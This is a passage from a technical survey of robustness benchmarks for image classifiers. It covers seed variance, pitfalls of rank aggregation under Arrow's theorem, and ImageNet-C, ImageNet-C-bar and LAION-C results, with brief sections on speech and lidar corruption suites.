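Training usually starts from random internal values and takes the images in random order, so repeating it with a different random seed gives a different model. Thapa and Karki trained a version of Barnamala on the character labels alone with five seeds, and the resulting models made 43, 40, 42, 35 and 39 errors. The best and worst differ by eight errors, about the same as the gap between the first and fourth networks in their comparison. A developer who reported only the best result could therefore move from near the bottom of those four to the top.

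Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models, each with 100 seeds. Among the image classifiers, average performance did not predict how much results varied between seeds. Larger classifiers had fewer outliers but no less spread overall. A high rank or large size is therefore no reason to skip repeat runs. They also review earlier work by Pham and colleagues, who found that random elements of training could change accuracy by up to 10.8%, and differences in hardware and software alone by up to 2.9%. These are the largest effects found and may not be typical.

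Seeds may matter more on unfamiliar data than on clean test images, because ordinary training does little to control how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. Barnamala gives some evidence of this. On the standard test set, the standard deviation between seeds for its main version was only 2.1 errors, or 0.015 percentage points. On digits from a separate collection, with different writers and scanners, Thapa and Karki report an accuracy of 76.6% ± 3.7 points. If the 3.7 points is also the standard deviation between seeds, it is more than 200 times as large. Part of the difference arises because accuracy near 100% has almost no room to vary, but a small spread on clean images is still a poor guide to the spread on other data.

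Training seeds matter to a buyer who plans to retrain the model, and to a researcher who claims that one training method is more robust than another. A buyer who will install one particular trained file can ignore them, because the file will not change.

Suppose two methods have true average errors of 40% and 41% under corruption, and each method's error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If researchers train one model with each method, they will get the order wrong about one time in six, even with unlimited test images. With five seeds per method, the risk falls to about one in 80.

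### The choice of conditions

A database of robustness results published in 2023 shows how much a ranking can depend on the type of corruption. It covers the 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers that share one overall layout and differ only in six operations inside a repeated block. The researchers tested every design on CIFAR-10-C and compared the rankings under different corruptions.

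They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. For two rankings without ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and a $\tau$ of 0 means that half the pairs change order. The rankings by different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so knowing which of two designs did better under one corruption often helped little in predicting which did better under another. The design with the highest clean accuracy and the design with the highest mean accuracy under corruption were also different, although they differ in only two of the six operations.

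This result comes from designs so similar that small differences decide many of their places, and some of those differences may be due to chance in training. A typical leaderboard includes old and new models with very different clean accuracy. The more accurate models tend to do better under most corruptions, so the rankings agree more. But buyers usually choose among a few models of similar quality, which is closer to the situation in NAS-Bench-201. The low correlations that Laugros and colleagues found between categories of corruption also suggest that rankings depend on the corruptions tested.

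Thapa and Karki's two networks are a more recent example. Their accuracies are nearly equal on clean characters but differ widely under corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption family | Barnamala | MallaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| Blur | 97.0 | 37.6 |
| Contrast | 75.5 | 11.5 |
| Mean of the three | 75.7 | 38.7 |

Barnamala's overall accuracy is almost twice MallaNet's, but it scores 12 points lower under noise. With blur and contrast weighted equally, MallaNet would beat Barnamala overall only if noise had more than about 83% of the total weight. Modest changes to the weights therefore would not change the overall order, but that order is wrong for someone who needs to read grainy scans. Thapa and Karki, who note this reversal, rebuilt MallaNet from its published description. They suspect that its fixed scaling of pixel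 values contributes to its poor result under low contrast, so different preprocessing might narrow the gap there.

### Averaging ranks instead of errors

Some comparisons average a model's rank across conditions instead of its error rate. This prevents one condition with very large differences between models from dominating the score, and lets testers combine measures with different units.

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) used mean ranks to compare four small networks on seven collections of medical images under five kinds of corruption. ZACH-ViT had the best mean rank, 1.57, followed by TransMIL at 2.00, ABMIL at 3.14 and Minimal-ViT at 3.29. The gap between the top two is only three places in total over the seven collections. If they swapped neighbouring places on two collections where ZACH-ViT was ahead, TransMIL would lead. On clean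 images, the total gap was one place. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero ran no formal tests and reasonably describe mean rank as a coarse signal.

A deeper flaw of mean rank is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A ranks first and model B second in conditions 1 and 2, and B beats A in condition 3. A's mean rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B's is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67, so A leads. Then models C and D are added, which rank third and fourth in conditions 1 and 2 but fall between B and A in condition 3. A drops to fourth in condition 3, which raises its mean rank to (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. B's mean rank is still 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's performance has changed.

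| Model | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although the error rates of A and B have not changed. In condition 3, A drops from second to fourth because two more models fall into the gap between A and B. A developer could exploit this by entering several near-copies of a model that fall into such a gap.

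*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in published results for language models. The researchers ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

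Mean rank lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two models to depend only on how those two compare. Comparing each pair of models by how many conditions each one wins has this property, but the results can form a cycle. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

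Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of voting, shows that a better way of combining ranks cannot remove the problem entirely. With three or more models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these demands for every possible set of rankings:

- It produces a consistent order.
- It puts one model above another if every condition does.
- It does not let a single condition decide everything.
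- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gordienko and colleagues show that majority comparisons give a consistent order if the rankings have enough structure. One such structure exists when testers can arrange the models along a line so that each measure ranks models lower the further they lie, on either side, from a single best point. In a corruption suite, the line might run from models that are best at noise to models that are best at blur. In the paper's data, such a line existed for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested. Circles and flips may be less common in a corruption suite, because a good classifier tends to do well under many corruptions, whereas accuracy, speed and answer length often trade off against each other. Testers can check their own profiles for circles and flips.

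Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's theorem to multi-task benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Their accompanying project, BenchBench, measures how much the order of the models differs from task to task and how much irrelevant changes affect the final ranking. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the final ranking was clearly less stable when the order differed more between tasks.

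If the same holds for corruption suites, choosing corruptions that overlap little, to cover more kinds of damage, should make the overall ranking less stable. This is no reason to go back to fifteen similar corruptions, since their ranking would be stable mainly because they all measure the same ability.

Averaging error rates avoids the dependence on other entrants, since adding D and E cannot change the mean error of A or B. Testers who prefer ranks can publish a fixed panel of reference models and count how many each new model beats in each condition. New entrants then cannot affect one another's scores, but the choice of panel matters, much as the choice of baseline does for mCE.

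### Reporting a ranking with its uncertainty

Two complete rankings can be highly correlated even when many close competitors have changed order. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored hundreds of language models on five benchmarks using about half the questions. They kept the questions that least favoured particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, and preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty. The old and new rankings had Kendall coefficients of 0.90 to 0.95, and only about 2.5% to 4% of all pairs of models from different families changed order.

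However, among pairs of models that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks. Random selections of the same size and mix reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs on those four, so the kind of question mattered as well as the smaller number of questions. On the fifth benchmark, both methods reversed about a third. These tests used questions instead of corrupted images, but the same arithmetic applies to any long leaderboard. Most pairs of models are far apart and keep the coefficient high even when close neighbours swap places.

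Testers should publish a rank interval for each model. They can get one from the bootstrap with little extra computation by ranking all the models in each draw and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks across draws. An entry might read "fourth, with an interval from second to seventh". If the ranking compares training methods, each draw should also pick one of the available seeds at random for each method, so that the interval includes variation from training.

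Models without a statistically significant difference between them should be listed as tied. Grouping them takes care, because two models can each tie with a third and still differ from each other. If the margin on each difference is 0.7 points, a model with an error of 40.0% ties with one at 40.5%, which ties with one at 41.0%, but the models at 40.0% and 41.0% differ. A simple solution is to define the top group as the leader and every model that paired tests cannot distinguish from it, and to publish the remaining pairwise results as well.

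Neither step tests how the choice of conditions affects the ranking. Testers can check this by recomputing the ranking with each corruption family left out in turn. ImageNet-C has four families, so this takes four recalculations and no new predictions. If two models swap places when one family is missing, their order depends on that family, and the leaderboard should mark it as uncertain. ANT's lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C depends heavily on noise and blur, so it is an obvious candidate for this check.

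A ranking can stay the same when any one family is left out and still be wrong for a particular use. Barnamala leads MallaNet by at least 23 points whichever of the three families is omitted, even though MallaNet does better under noise. Testers should also publish the ranking within each family, which makes this reversal easy to see.

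## What comparisons of image classifiers have found

One classifier can rank above another on a corruption suite for several reasons. It may be more accurate on all kinds of pictures or have a better architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections in the network), or its developers may have trained it better. Its training data may also have included pictures much like the corrupted ones in the test. Readers can't tell from the ranking alone which reason applies, and the reason affects how well the ranking will hold under other conditions.

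### Accuracy and the early networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from their 2019 ImageNet-C results that better general accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images and that robustness itself had barely changed. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. It was even higher for some of the networks in between, such as VGG-19 at 122.9.

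ResNet-50 does about as well on corrupted pictures as its clean accuracy would predict, judging by AlexNet's results. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has the higher retention ratio, keeping 0.51 of its clean accuracy to AlexNet's 0.37, but a more accurate model normally keeps a larger share. The odds of a correct answer (accuracy divided by error) allow for this. Corruption reduces AlexNet's odds from 1.30 to 0.27, a factor of 4.9, and ResNet-50's from 3.18 to 0.64, a factor of 5.0.

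Some other networks in the same study did better than their accuracy would predict.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but has the lower mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich credit designs that combine more features within the network, and also found that the larger member of each family was more robust. But they tested finished networks, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Adding pictures repainted in the style of artworks to ResNet-50's training data lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, almost as much as switching to ResNeXt-50 would have.

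### Architectures under aligned training

To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, researchers have to train the networks themselves. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust ART* for 49 architectures from 15 families. Most were convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process each one using information from the rest, and MLP-Mixers, which also use patches but combine them with simpler layers.

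Every network trained on ImageNet for up to 100 passes through the data, with the same random crops, mirror images and small colour changes. The only deliberate difference was the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers. The convolutional networks used SGD, while the transformers and mixers used AdamW because training them with SGD fails. Tang and colleagues also sampled 1,200 smaller variants from three large networks and tested 11 training techniques by switching each one on or off. The whole project used computing time equivalent to about 20 years on a single graphics processor.

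They ranked the networks on common corruptions, on deliberate attacks, and on what they call system noise, meaning small differences in the software that decodes and resizes a picture. The top three in four of their rankings were:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
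| AutoAttack (deliberate attacks) | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-B |
| System noise | EfficientNet-B4 | DenseNet-201 | ResNeXt-50 |

The models that rank highest under attack are all transformers, while those that rank highest on the other three tests are all convolutional. Tang and colleagues conclude that, among networks of similar size, convolutional networks are the most robust to common corruptions, followed by transformers and then mixers.

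Some earlier studies had found that transformers were better than convolutional networks on corrupted pictures. Tang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unequal training. Developers usually train transformers with heavy augmentation, and those studies had not used the same augmentation for the convolutional networks. Augmentation mostly improves results on corrupted pictures, so when training is unequal, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

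However, a shared training recipe can suit one family of networks better than another. The next table gives Tang and colleagues' results for three networks, along with the factor by which corruption divides the odds of a correct answer. They call their ImageNet-C score "1 − mCE", but ResNet-50's score of 41.4 is close to its average accuracy in the 2019 results (39%) and far from the 23.3 that its mCE of 76.7 would give. The score is probably average accuracy, so the last column treats it that way.

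| Model and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, aligned recipe | 76.3 | 41.4 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/16, aligned recipe | 66.7 | 30.0 | 4.7 |
| Mixer-B/16, aligned recipe | 62.6 | 26.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/16, recipe made for transformers | 75.1 | 41.5 | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16, aligned recipe with half adversarial training | 70.0 | 42.3 | 3.2 |
| Mixer-B/16, aligned recipe with half adversarial training | 68.3 | 38.4 | 3.5 |

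Under the aligned training recipe, corruption divides the odds of a correct classification by almost the same factor for all three families. ResNet-50 scores 11 points higher than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, but its higher accuracy on clean images accounts for about that much of a gap. With a recipe designed for transformers, ViT-B/16 nearly matches ResNet-50 on clean images and matches it on corrupted ones. Results from these three networks therefore give little evidence that convolution itself protects against noise or fog.

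In half adversarial training, half of the pictures in each batch are ordinary and half contain small changes computed to fool the network. This reduced the damage from corruption by much more than the gain in clean accuracy explains. The method suits transformers and mixers but lowers the clean accuracy of convolutional networks. When Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the altered pictures alone, its clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, and its ImageNet-C score also fell.

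Other techniques can reverse which family scores higher. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million pictures, raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 50.2 but ResNet-50's only from 41.4 to 42.7, which put the transformer 7.5 points ahead. Aligned training therefore suits researchers studying architectures, but buyers learn more from comparing finished models as their developers trained them.

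### Augmentation that resembles the test

Training can also raise a score by using images that resemble the test's corruptions. Most developers who report ImageNet-C results leave its 15 corruptions out of their training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this is not enough. They trained small classifiers with one type of augmentation at a time, never blur, and tested them on motion blur. Training on overlaid copies of shifted or otherwise displaced pictures gave much better results than the baseline, while training on colour changes gave no benefit. Overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

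To measure this kind of resemblance, they used a network with only basic augmentation in its training and took the values in its last hidden layer as a description of each picture. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the description of picture $x$. They describe an alteration $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it causes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

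Two alterations are similar if they change the descriptions in similar ways, even if their programs have nothing in common. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations the method produces. The formula uses the closest alteration in the sample instead of the average one.

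In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, gradually reducing the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. A classifier apparently needs only a few examples of a corruption to learn to cope with it, so the training alteration closest to the test alteration matters, and the average distance between training and test alterations is a poor guide to error.

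Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally meant fewer errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions. They suspect their measure handles it badly because brightness already varies so much between ordinary pictures.

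If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second suite, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring effects, and kept the ten that were farthest from ImageNet-C by a related measure. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with basic augmentation would perform about equally well on both suites, and they fixed the list of corruptions before looking at results for the special augmentation methods.

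The table gives average error rates in percent for ResNet-50. AutoAugment searches for the combination of augmentations that gives the best clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. The last two columns show how much each method lowers the baseline's error.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
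|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Art-style pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, but the size of the drop varies widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about 12%. ANT is just ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but behind it on ImageNet-C-bar, which is consistent with the results of Laugros and colleagues.

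Results on individual corruptions vary just as much. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on single-frequency noise, a regular wave pattern, from 79.0% to 48.0%, but lowers the error on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Most of AutoAugment's and Patch Gaussian's remaining gains come from two corruptions. When those two corruptions are excluded, both methods have an error of about 57%, the same as the baseline.

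Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness showed no consistent loss on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is not simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. One of them, a small vision transformer, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. The resemblance explanation has gaps, though. The gain from training on art-style pictures fell by two-thirds, although those pictures don't look like any of the corruptions. The distance measure also placed one new noise far from ImageNet-C, even though that noise is similar in concept to impulse noise.

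Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. In this comparison, ImageNet-C is a test set of only 15 items, which developers have consulted for years. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a second set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published are poorly suited to this because they are too similar to the main 15.

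### Training data from the web

Few developers could check every picture in a training set of billions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such training sets have made ImageNet-C a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar pictures. Their example is LAION, a family of huge collections of captioned web pictures. They searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from such pictures. The impulse-noise experiment makes this more plausible, since even a tiny share of distorted pictures may be enough.

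Li and colleagues therefore designed a suite, LAION-C, with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. The last two columns of the table give the percent accuracy of the best person and the best model on each distortion, averaged over five severity levels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
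| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures | 35.7 | 53.4 |

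The suite groups its 4,368 ImageNet test pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, because people can't reliably choose among 1,000 classes. Each picture appears in all 30 conditions, for a total of 131,040 images. Li and colleagues set the severities so that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to chance for either people or a standard vision transformer.

Li and colleagues cite their search as evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. They also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence, because a distortion can also lower scores by hiding the object. In a separate experiment, they gave a large vision transformer extra training on other pictures with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a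 lack of training on the distortions, not from information missing from the images.

The third kind of evidence is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages $\mu$ and the spreads $\Sigma$ of these numbers in two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

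The FID between LAION and LAION-C is about 70, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, so LAION-C as a whole looks less like the web than ImageNet-C does. LAION could still contain images like those in LAION-C, since photo mosaics, collages and glitch art all exist online. Mintun and colleagues found that the nearest training examples matter more than the average. LAION-C is probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but calling it wholly new would be too strong.

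### What separates models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 classifiers and two general-purpose models that take pictures and text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The latter two date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The table shows some of the models tested, with the source of the main pre-training data in brackets where it helps the comparison.

| Model | Clean ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
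|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H (LAION) | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (LAION) | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21K) | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet only) | 81.2 | 19.9 |

Clean accuracy still explains much of the ranking, since the top models are also the most accurate on clean pictures. Architecture seems to matter less. ViT-H is a transformer and ConvNeXt-XXL is a convolutional network, but both were trained on LAION and have equal clean accuracy. They differ by 2.5 points on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues designed to detect differences of three points.

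Training on web pictures does not guarantee a good score. ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21K, scores 10.7 points better than ViT-B/32, trained on the much larger LAION, although their clean accuracy is the same. ViT-B/16 also cuts pictures into smaller patches, so the training data may not be the reason.

The two EVA models learned through masked image modelling, which hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps when stickers or shapes cover the object. The sticker results fit this idea, with EVA-G scoring 53.4% and ViT-H only 24.6%. But BEiT-v2-L, also trained this way, scores 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so masking can't be the full explanation.

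Li and colleagues also say that LAION-C separates models better than older suites do. For nine models pre-trained on LAION, they report a standard deviation in performance of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common test sets. Four LAION-trained models have published overall scores, which range from 36.4% to 57.3% with a standard deviation of only about 10, so the figure of 27 probably includes differences between severities or distortions as well as between models.

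Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall coefficient of 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order between the two suites. LAION-C adds information, but a model that does well on one suite usually does well on the other.

### Models against people

In the 2017 experiments, people did far better than networks on noisy pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, with 90 people and 85,120 answers. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machines were closing the gap and did better with larger training sets, but still made different mistakes from people.

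On LAION-C, the best models match or beat the best people. Li and colleagues recruited 20 students, excluded one who reported extreme tiredness, and collected 600 answers from each of the other 19, for a total of 11,400. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark room, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students who performed well earned a small bonus. The warm-up used different distortions, so the students had no practice on the test ones.

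The average student scored 47.0%, below GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues give 55.2% for the "best human observer", against 67.5% for EVA-G. The 55.2% is an average of the best human scores on the six distortions, so no single person achieved it. Each student saw only two distortions, so each best score is the best of about six people. Each best score also has a margin of error of up to six points, because each person saw 300 pictures per distortion. Comparing the best of about six people with the best of many more models also favours the models.

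These weaknesses can't explain gaps of 35 or 40 points on the checkerboard and the shapes. But the models' overall lead depends on which distortions the suite includes. A suite of only mosaics, vertical lines and glitches would produce a tie, with the best people averaging 64.0% and EVA02-L averaging 63.3%.

The models' lead on stickers is also hard to interpret. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models guess the answer from the remaining background. Water is a reasonable clue to a boat, but a model that relies on it may fail when the boat is on a trailer.

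To see whether models and people fail on the same pictures, Li and colleagues used error consistency. Let $p_o$ be the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose a model and a person are each right on 60% of pictures. By chance, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so $p_e$ is 0.52. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The best models reached human accuracy on LAION-C, but $\kappa$ was never much above 0.4, so their mistakes were not much like people's. However, each student saw different pictures, so we can't tell from the experiment how consistent two people would have been with each other. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) studies the same question with 31 models and 14 sets of distorted pictures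 for which human answers already exist.

### Does an artificial distortion measure anything a user will meet?

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions, such as turning a picture into a mosaic of other pictures, are highly artificial, but defend them as a substitute for unexpected inputs. They argue that web-trained models have probably seen every realistic corruption already, so only an unrealistic one can show how a model handles something new. Such a test could matter for a system that will run for years in places its developers can't fully predict.

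Prior exposure to the test corruptions is less of a concern when choosing a classifier for a known camera. If the classifier must work in fog and the model learned about fog from the web, that is a good reason to expect it to work, provided that the fog in the test resembles the fog at the site. Familiarity with the corruptions makes ImageNet-C a weaker test of generalisation, but the benchmark still measures accuracy on the corruptions it contains.

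Mintun and colleagues' results also suggest that robustness carries over mainly between similar alterations. Li and colleagues picked distortions for LAION-C that are unlike common web pictures, whereas most faults of ordinary cameras do appear in web pictures. A classifier that improves on LAION-C might therefore improve little on pictures that are blurred or taken in low light. The LAION-C and ImageNet-C rankings partly agree, which is some evidence against this, but they may agree only because better classifiers do better on both.

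A few of LAION-C's distortions loosely resemble everyday ones. Stickers and shapes hide parts of an object, as leaves or dirt on a lens might, and the checkerboard changes brightness from place to place, as patchy shade does. Li and colleagues didn't test this resemblance against real pictures. A buyer can reasonably use LAION-C to choose between models that perform equally well on the distortions expected at the site, but results on those distortions should count for more.

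### Newer models on the older suites

ImageNet-C can still separate strong models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Meta vision model that learned from pictures without human labels. To compare it with other large models, its developers kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. DINOv3's clean accuracy was 88.4%, slightly below the 89.1% of SigLIP 2, a Google model that learned from pictures and captions. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DINOv3 scored 19.6 and SigLIP 2 scored 30.0.

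If these scores are mCEs, as seems likely, they correspond to average errors of very roughly 15% and 24%. Clean accuracy can't explain this gap, because SigLIP 2 is the more accurate model on clean images. The gap also suggests that ImageNet-C can still distinguish between models. The figures come from DINOv3's own developers, and the comparison can't show whether DINOv3 generalises better or had more useful distorted pictures in its training data.

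Noise may be the hardest type of corruption in ImageNet-C for current models. When Zaigrajew and colleagues applied its corruptions to a few visual concepts in 2026, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across the models they tried. Their task was much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so the other corruptions may still lower accuracy on the full task.

Some developers now test on several suites, which makes it easier to spot a gain that comes from familiarity with one suite's corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which presents a method for making classifiers more robust, uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and 3D Common Corruptions. It also applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to a newer set of test photographs. If a method lowers the error only on ImageNet-C, its developers have probably fitted it to those 15 corruptions.

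## Suites for other kinds of input

Testers also build suites for speech, laser scans, charts and text. As with photographs, they damage clean test items at fixed severities and run every model on the same files. The assumption that the damage leaves the correct answer unchanged is less reliable than with photographs; it is usually safe for speech but often doubtful for text.

### Speech

The main corruptions of speech are background noise, reverberation and compression. To add noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, a program scales the noise and adds it to the recording:

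$$y=s+g\,n,\qquad g=\sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n\,10^{R/10}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the clean speech, $n$ is the noise, $P_s$ and $P_n$ are their average powers, and $R$ is the ratio in decibels. If the two recordings start with equal power, the program multiplies the noise by 0.1 for a ratio of 20 decibels, by 1 for 0 decibels and by 1.8 for −5 decibels. Severity therefore has a physical unit, but different noises at the same ratio may not be equally hard to handle. The recogniser that Droppo and colleagues tested on Aurora-2 did worse in babble than in car noise at 0 decibels.

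Reverberation is sound that reaches the microphone late, after bouncing off walls. Programs add it by convolution, the operation behind most image blurs, and can use a recording of a short click in a real room as the kernel. Codecs compress speech for phone networks and video calls, much as JPEG compresses images. None of these corruptions changes what the speaker said, so the transcript stays correct. But people raise their voices in noisy places, so speech recorded in a quiet place with noise added later differs from speech recorded in the same noise.

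The usual score is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "turn left here" and the program writes "turn left over there now". The program's transcript has one wrong word and two extra ones, so its error rate is 100%, even though it got two of the three spoken words right. One more extra word would raise the rate to 133%. Accuracy would then be negative, and so would the retention ratio. The mean corruption error (mCE) avoids this problem because it uses only error rates.

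*Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for speech recognition, draws on speech and image research, citing ImageNet-C, the Aurora framework and the REVERB challenge, a common test for reverberant speech.

### Laser scanners for driving

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points at known distances. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates eight corruptions of such clouds, each at three severities.

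| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Severe weather | Fog, rain, snow |
| External disturbance | Motion blur, missing beams |
| Sensor failure | Crosstalk, incomplete echoes, a different sensor |

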